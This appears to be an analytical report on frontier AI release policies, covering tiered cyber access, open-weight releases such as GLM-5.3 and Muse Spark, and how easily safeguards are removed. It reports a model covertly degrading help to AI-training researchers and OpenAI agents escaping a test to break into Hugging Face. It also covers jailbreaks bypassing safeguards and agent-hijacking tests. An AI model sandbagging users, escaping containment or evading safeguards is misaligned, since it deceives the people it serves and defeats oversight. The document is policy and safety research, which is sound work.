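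A week later Anthropic found a way to sell the same capabilities more widely. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model. Fable is open to the public with all the safeguards on, while approved users of Mythos have safeguards lifted in their own field. A cybersecurity team, for instance, gets looser cyber filters but keeps the biology filters. The arrangement has continued through version 5.2, released in November 2026. Ordinary customers lose very little when they use AI agents for scientific research. On a test of that work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene.

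Anthropic could not publish Fable's weights and still keep Mythos restricted, because much of the difference between them lies in classifiers that run beside the model on Anthropic's servers. Someone who downloaded Fable could run it without the classifiers and would in effect have Mythos.

### Who gets in

In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers and accepts applications. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two tiers named Blue and Red.

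| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Identity check, description of the work, secure accounts |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of professional testing, background checks |
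| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authority to test them, review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on several general models | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
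| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, with models trained for cybersecurity | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Individuals who apply to OpenAI show a government ID, and the company also checks signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A physical key then makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. Under their contract, organisations must also cover claims against OpenAI that result from someone using their credentials in breach of the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.

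OpenAI's tiers also differ in the models they offer. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complete advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but this raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% and is available only to Red users. Blue access still helps with less extreme work that the filters would otherwise block, but for the most dangerous tasks, the important decision is who gets GPT-5.6-Cyber.

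The companies make nearly all decisions about access themselves. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, but Anthropic otherwise decides, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

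### Objections to control by the developer

Customers of a closed model have to trust what the developer tells them about it, and Anthropic damaged that trust when it launched Fable 5. Without telling them, the model gave worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to send such requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

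Closed developers reply that outsiders can test their safeguards without having the weights. Before the launch, people seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, which Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed. American government researchers tested the safeguards in June and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Such tests can show how well the filters work, though not always how they fail in practice. They do not let an ordinary customer check how the company handles stored conversations, or whether it has changed the model since the test.

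Another worry is that restricted access lets developers choose who may use the best tools, which overlaps with Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and harms humanity on balance. Access rules can also affect competition between security companies. Anthropic's programme does not yet approve products in which a security firm's customers can prompt the model themselves, and Daybreak's ordinary terms forbid any use in products for customers. A firm whose application fails may therefore have to compete against others with better tools.

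Anthropic has responded by widening access and asking for rules that bind everyone. It has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing. Published criteria are an improvement on private lobbying, but the same company still writes the criteria, applies them and sells the product. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to the same company.

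Restricted access shuts out some of the defenders it should help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them met high refusal rates on the leading models. Verification can also fail. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said that Anthropic's programme admitted them instantly, while OpenAI's rejected their personal application even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher suspected a software bug, and one complaint cannot show how common the problem is. Formal requirements are a more general obstacle, because a talented newcomer may not meet them. To support an application for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a testing firm needs one of several proofs in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation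 or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with none of these must, among other things, have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

The developers answer that they can correct these errors. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, though high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Anthropic also says Fable's updated biology classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Better classifiers can reduce mistakes, but some trade-off will remain as long as attackers and defenders ask for the same things.

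Finally, restricted access suits companies that sell access. White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied that a ban on open-weight models would have shielded American companies from competition, but that this had never been the goal. Opposing a ban that would have helped the company is some evidence of sincerity. Requiring customers to let Anthropic keep their data adds a little more, since the company says the policy costs it business.

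The measures that Anthropic does support would often help it commercially too. Open-weight developers could find mandatory tests harder to pass because they cannot rely on filters running on their own servers. Anthropic presents Fable's distillation classifier as a way to stop others from copying the model's abilities and releasing them without safeguards, but the classifier would also hinder a competitor that copied them and kept every safeguard.

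## Do developers release models as their stated beliefs suggest?

Anthropic's safety arguments tend to favour what it sells, as do those of most developers that defend open weights. Release decisions are better evidence of what developers believe, especially when a different decision would have earned them more. Among the open-weight developers, DeepSeek comes closest to acting on its founder's stated views. Meta and Mistral publish some models and sell access to others. Z.ai, a Beijing company that wants cyber defence to be open to everyone, held back a model's weights for safety reasons in August 2026 and published them within two weeks.

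### Meta's retreat from open release and partial return

In the Llama years, Meta's practice mostly matched its stated beliefs. It offered the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. From Llama 2 onwards, almost anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. In a public letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. He added that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to models. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry while rivals earned more from their closed models.

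Zuckerberg qualified this position a year later. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He didn't name any capability that would lead Meta to keep a model closed, so the caveat left the company free to decide either way.

Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it on 8 April 2026 as the first of a new family. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it was Meta's first AI model in a year and that it did well on some health and image tests but fell short in coding. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama and reported that Zuckerberg promised open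 models later in the same family.

Meta began to fulfil the promise four months later, on 10 August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop. It said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It did so on 15 October under a new name, Muse Spark Open, though by then it had newer models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2.

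| Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Kept them closed |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Published them at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Sold access first, then published them on 15 October 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Launched the model before deciding whether to publish them |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Launched the model three days before Muse Spark Open, without public weights |

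Meta told users that Muse Spark Open is less capable than Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). AiSeek counted Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight model in the family, after Glimmer, so Wonder's weights were not public at that point. The decision whether to release version 1.3 may matter more. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If so, releasing its weights would have given everyone a stronger model than any they could already download.

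Meta kept its August promise, which covered only "some" models. But the way it did so fits a company that sells its best model and publishes the weights after a better model has replaced it. In the August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A developer that publishes its best weights at once gives away some of that lead. Meta published the 1.2 weights 66 days after promising them. It also gave the model more safety training before publication, so the reason for the delay may not have been commercial.

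### Who at Meta decides that a model is safe to open

Since February 2025, Meta has had written rules for when it would refuse to release a model. Its Frontier AI Framework sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would release a model of moderate risk, hold back one of high risk until it had reduced the risk, and stop developing one of critical risk. Meta was the best-known defender of openness at the time, but it did not hold that every model should be public.

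For Muse Spark Open, Meta used a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It attributes the additional safety training to considerations specific to open weights. Meta put the detailed results in a separate model card and promised a full evaluation report later, so people could download the model before they could read the full case for its safety.

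Zuckerberg also gave up some authority over releases, at least on paper. He wrote in August that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta was therefore giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. He urged other developers to take a similar step and favoured an industry-wide version.

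This could turn a stated belief into a constraint. If the board finds that a model fails the criteria, Meta's management would have to hold the model back or openly overrule its own safety process. The strength of the constraint depends on the criteria and on how independent the directors are. Zuckerberg acknowledged in the same passage that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so he has great influence over who sits on the board. The board's first refusal or delay of a release would be better evidence of a constraint than the rule itself.

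### Mistral's two product ranges

Mistral's early releases were as open as its rhetoric. It published Mistral 7B in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and change the model commercially. The version tuned for conversation had no moderation mechanism, and Mistral invited the community to help it develop guardrails. Releasing the model before developing guardrails fits the view that safety comes from many people working on a model in public.

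Within six months, the company began to keep some of its strongest models closed. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which customers could use only through Mistral's API or Microsoft's cloud. Arthur Mensch told Le Monde that commercial sales would pay for expensive research and that Mistral would keep two product ranges. In July 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large 2 with downloadable weights, but companies had to buy a licence for commercial use. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December.

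Mensch candidly gave a commercial reason for the closed models, not a safety one. Selling closed models still weakens Mistral's 2023 argument that open models are safeguards against misuse, because outsiders can't inspect the closed ones. The closed models conflict less with Mistral's later promise of independence from American providers. For instance, Mistral offered to install Medium 3 on customers' own machines, where they can keep using it without Mistral publishing the weights. This gives paying customers most of the protection against a sudden shutdown that open weights would provide, but it doesn't help independent researchers.

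Mistral's main safety product, the Shieldstral classifier, is consistent with the company's stated beliefs because whoever has the weights decides whether to use it.

### DeepSeek publishes its best models but gives few safety reasons

DeepSeek's licences became more permissive as its models improved. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 under a licence that forbade military use and several other harmful uses. A month later it released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed others to distil R1. In March 2025 it moved an updated V3 to the MIT licence as well.

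The company did test R1 for safety, and it reported the results in a peer-reviewed paper in Nature in September 2025. The team warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that users can weaken a public model's protections by training it further. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the level of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when an external system screened requests and answers.

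These statements were frank, but the paper came out about eight months after the weights. The higher safety rating also applied to R1 running inside a service like DeepSeek's own, but many people were running it elsewhere.

DeepSeek also gives up money by publishing. On 13 August 2026 it raised the peak price of its V4-Pro model from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens (words or parts of words), according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Lü Qian, 2026, *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*). When a model's weights are public under a permissive licence, another company can host it and charge less, so DeepSeek limits its own pricing power with every model it publishes. This supports Liang Wenfeng's claim that openness matters to the company for reasons beyond immediate profit. His reasons are respect, talent and a stronger Chinese technical community, so the record is good evidence that DeepSeek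 believes in openness but poor evidence that it believes openness makes AI safer.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, is the clearest example of an open-weight developer adopting a practice of restricted-access developers. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards.

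GLM-5.3's skill at hacking partly surprised its developer, Z.ai. The model has the same 753-billion-parameter base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got all the improvement from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from huge amounts of text. The company had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew.

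Z.ai published these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in code and confirming them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in 2 and 6 hours, out of 869 | 29 and 39 | 105 and 130 | 181 and 247 | 216 and 293 |

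Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, and Lü all attributed the figures for Anthropic's model to Mythos 5. But Z.ai's own card lists them under Fable 5 "with fallback", the same model with its public safeguards on. Those safeguards block exploit development, so at least the high attack scores probably belong to Mythos.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to mean much. It amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai tested its model only once. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3%, so several developers had reached about the same level at finding flaws. The larger change was in exploitation, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results but remained well behind the American models. Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym times for how fast each model produces text, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, so they aren't actual elapsed hours.

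During the delay, Z.ai gave early access to a small group of security partners in controlled environments. It said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before.

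Despite the delay, Z.ai argued for openness. It said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control them. In a post on X that Axios quoted, the company wrote that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield". It started a programme called Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to a model for defensive work.

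Z.ai had some evidence for this argument. According to Lü, it had worked with Tsinghua University, Tencent and other partners to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects since GLM-5.2's release. The partners had begun submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 had also helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent after the leading American models refused to assist. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had blocked a defender, and Hugging Face did not need the strongest available model for the work.

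Z.ai's promise of trusted access is harder to reconcile with publishing the weights. Z.ai can give verified users more access than everyone else on its own servers, but once the weights are public, its restriction lasts only until someone finds a way around the model's training. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would not control how people modify or use the model. In effect, it restricted access for two weeks to give defenders a head start.

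OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the page announcing GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that the warning came only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. That incident shows that a closed developer's model can also do damage outside the developer's control, though it doesn't make Brockman wrong about open weights.

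According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The licence is close to the MIT licence, except for one clause that applies above a $10 billion threshold. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory than the original.

The early publication makes it hard to say what the delay was for. If the tests went well, there was no reason to wait. But a staged release protects people only if the developer is prepared to stop at one of the stages. Z.ai had announced a release date before it finished the tests, and it is unclear which result would have led it to keep the weights private.

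### Anthropic's report and the answers to it

Five weeks later, on 29 September, Anthropic's security researchers concluded that Z.ai's safeguards were very weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

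*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises a comparison of GLM-5.3's skills with those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks taken from open-source projects, it gained full control of the program in 4, against 6 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model had succeeded in none of those 100 tasks, and Anthropic saw this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

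These figures measure something different from Z.ai's own, which seem to show a larger gap. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and used Mythos Preview for comparison. Z.ai used an ExploitBench score, which includes partial credit, and compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's later, stronger model. Both sets of results can be right, because in August GLM-5.3 was close to April's best restricted model and clearly behind June's.

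In one trial, a researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 while it worked for a day on a copy of a popular browser. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but others reached similar conclusions. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI later used it to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users.

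The safeguards are harder to compare. Claude's include classifiers on Anthropic's servers, while Z.ai can run similar filters only for people who use GLM-5.3 through its own service. An attacker will choose the downloaded version, so testing a model without such filters is a fair way to judge its danger. But part of the difference between the models then comes from publishing the weights, and would remain even if Z.ai had trained its model more carefully.

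The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave the best answer to the alarm about harm from GLM-5.3's publication. In early October, he wrote that the model had been public for more than a month with little sign that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. In his view, that would have accelerated an existing rise in attacks rather than caused a sudden jump.

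Weeks later, people were calling a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) said he still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal using Epoch AI's page against Firefox would still have to get people to visit the page.

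The October wave weakens Lambert's earlier reassurance, because a month was too short to judge, but it does not settle the dispute. A rise in reported vulnerabilities doesn't show which models people used to find them, and many of the people looking were defenders trying to find them before attackers did.

### What commercial interest explains

The simplest explanation of these decisions is that each developer does what makes it money. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more cautious. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) notes that both sides have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips no matter who made the model, but Anthropic earns nothing when a customer replaces Claude with a downloaded model.

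Openness also suits companies trying to catch up. A little-known developer can get thousands of programmers to try its model by giving it away. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order that led Anthropic to shut down two of its models. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thinks Z.ai wanted to exploit resentment of Anthropic's hidden restrictions on AI researchers, and says Chinese open-weight developers have long taken such "easy marketing wins". Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

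Meta has a further reason to make models cheap. Advertising pays for much of its AI work, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on subscriptions and API sales, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* explains. Zuckerberg has attacked the "very high margins" in other developers' prices. Each good model that is free or cheap puts pressure on those margins and costs Meta less than it costs its rivals.

Competition appears to be pushing closed developers to lower their prices. In August 2026 OpenAI cut the API price of one of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Lü attributes the cuts to competition from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Closed developers would therefore gain if governments made powerful open-weight models harder to release, whatever the effect on safety. Chinese developers were raising their prices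 at the same time, which suggests some had used cheap, open models to win customers and were now trying to earn more from those customers.

Positions on distillation follow the same pattern. Anthropic, whose models others want to copy, asks for policies against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg defended the practice in his August essay for Meta, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta was then behind the leading closed developers and stood to gain from distilling their models. It also made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own closed model, Muse Spark.

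Still, commercial interest explains some decisions only after the fact, because it can account equally well for opening a weak model and for keeping one closed. If companies open their models when they are behind, Meta should have opened the first Muse Spark, which was weak at coding, but it kept the model closed. Commercial interest could explain that choice too if Meta wanted to build its own assistant and sell access to developers, which is plausible because it now charges for services such as image generation.

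Meta's change of business fits the theory better than a change of beliefs would. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them. Two years later it was selling access and had become more selective about what it published. Zuckerberg had also begun to stress the risks of superintelligence, so safety concerns may have contributed. But if safety had been the main reason, Meta would probably have said which danger kept the first Muse Spark closed and what had changed by October.

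A company's commercial motive is a reason to give less weight to its own assurances and more to tests by people with no financial stake, though it doesn't refute the company's safety argument.

### Decisions that cost the developer something

A few decisions are harder to explain by profit. The best example on the open side is DeepSeek's use of the MIT licence, which lets any company host DeepSeek's models and keep all the income. DeepSeek has accepted this with model after model. Publication also brings it fame and recruits, but it could have had much of that under a licence that reserved commercial hosting for itself, as Mistral did with Large 2.

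Meta gave up less with Muse Spark Open. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI began hosting the model on the day of its release, so they can now win customers who would otherwise have paid Meta. But the licence still limits commercial use, and Meta already had a better model to sell. Meta would have to release the weights of a current best-selling model to show that it values openness above income.

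Z.ai's delay is weak evidence that the company was concerned about safety. It risked annoying developers who wanted the model, and it drew attention to a danger in its own product. But it waited only 11 days, and its warning also advertised the model by inviting journalists to compare an open Chinese model with Anthropic's restricted one. Spending longer on safeguards would have been stronger evidence, especially since Anthropic found that simple techniques defeated the ones Z.ai shipped.

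Among developers of closed models, Anthropic probably gave up the most income when it withheld Mythos Preview. For two months it did not sell its strongest model to the public, although organisations were lobbying for access. The restriction also made the model famous and gave Anthropic close ties to some of the world's largest companies, but a company interested only in income could have launched the model widely in April with weaker safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, which shows that a seller of closed models will sometimes give one away. This cost OpenAI relatively little because it kept its stronger models to sell.

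Meta can show what it believes by how it releases Muse Spark 1.3. Wang said the model was good enough to sell against the best closed models and stronger than any Chinese model, so releasing it openly would mean giving up income. If Meta keeps it closed for safety, its board can name the criterion the model failed, and outsiders can then check whether Meta applies the same criterion to models it wants to release openly.

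## Can safeguards survive once anyone can modify a model?

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before it published the weights, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 partly to strengthen its safeguards. These safeguards protect much less if people who download the models can remove them. Researchers call how well a safeguard built into the weights survives later changes its "tamper resistance". Training a model to refuse harmful requests, the usual safeguard, has very little tamper resistance. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better, at least for biology and in small models.

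### Why trained refusals are weak protection

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. This second stage changes which requests the model answers but removes little of its knowledge, so someone who wants the dangerous answers back doesn't have to teach it the subject again.

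Several research groups have tried to make such safeguards last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these attempts and reported that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo them. A step is one small update to the weights, so this is very little work compared with building a model. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a criminal group could afford it, and only one person has to pay, since they can share the altered copy with everyone else.

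Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They add that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may accidentally make it less safe.

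Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can therefore only hope to make tampering expensive. That would still be useful, since a safeguard that cost millions of dollars to remove would stop most criminals, though probably not a government.

### Two assessments of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, shows that an attacker may not need to remove any safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed an evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and, in its summary, called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" (CAISI, 2026).

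The evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers without adding any filters, as a private user might. They tested the American closed models with the filters that the public gets, so part of those models' advantage came from safeguards that no download includes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
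|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks, each with up to 300 messages | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, graded for compliance and detail but not for accuracy | Answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones |
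| Hijacking of AI agents | The most effective of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents | Never hijacked |

The first two results differ because the 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose and the exploit tasks did not. GLM-5.2 refused users who said they were attackers but helped with the same kind of work when nobody mentioned a victim. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed, offers little protection if an attacker can get help just by leaving out the motive.

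The hijacking result is more encouraging and more likely to last. In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in material that somebody else's AI agent reads. The victim is the person running the agent, who therefore has a strong reason to keep the protection in place. Refusals, by contrast, protect other people from the person running the model, who may want to remove that protection.

The nonprofit SaferAI published a harsher assessment in August. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, nor any of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

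The two assessments are consistent on cyber tasks, since CAISI also saw no refusals when it asked for exploits without giving a malicious reason. They differ more on biology, where CAISI found GLM-5.2 more cautious than other Chinese models while SaferAI found no caution at all. The choice of questions may explain this difference, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons can still answer a question that sounds like ordinary laboratory work.

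Neither assessment shows what a modified copy of GLM-5.2 would do. CAISI left every model's built-in safeguards in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. SaferAI counted refusals, but a model that refuses nothing may still lack skills that an attacker could train into it. Worst-case testing directly examines what a modified model would do.

Even if GLM-5.2 had refused every request in the test, Z.ai could have claimed only that the model was hard for a casual user to misuse, because an attacker with some skill could still have altered a copy. Closed models also fail such tests. The Next Web reported that testers at the nonprofit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of different universal jailbreaks, but xAI and Google can repair the versions that everyone uses.

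The fact that GLM-5.2 will help with cyber tasks matters more because the model is good at them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If retraining easily restores a model's hidden knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them removed potentially dangerous biology text from the data.

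Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Many of these documents must have been harmless, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

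The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test about laboratory techniques and other knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did poorly on it, and they saw no loss in unrelated skills. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

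The 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of each model's original training data, so a determined attacker with suitable text could train on much more. Filtering makes tampering considerably harder, but the experiment doesn't show that it would be too hard for a well-funded group.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, helped against this. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

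This limit may become more important as models get better at reading and reasoning. A strong model that was never trained on virology might still be able to explain a virology paper that a user gives it. Filtering would then be most effective against people who don't know what to look for, who may include many of the amateurs Amodei worries about.

By 2026, filtering training data had produced mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite several studies where it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one from 2025 where a form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They suspect that the details of the method matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes data about a whole field of science or engineering, but it has been less effective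 for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to obey harmful requests.

### Deleting part of a model before release

Filtering has a cost for legitimate users, because a vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer removed. The developer could train one model with the material and another without it, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. AE Studio, a software and AI alignment company, worked with Anthropic on a cheaper method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works in four steps:

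1. The developer adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, throughout an untrained model, with one module for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model reads virology text, the virology module always learns from it. The general part of the model learns from it only some of the time.
3. When the model reads ordinary text, the developer sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the general part learns to work with or without the modules.
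4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module. What remains behaves much like a model that never read the virology text.

For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules from the published file and could keep the complete model for vetted users. Nobody could switch the virology module back on, because the download would not contain it. The two versions would differ in their weights, unlike Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

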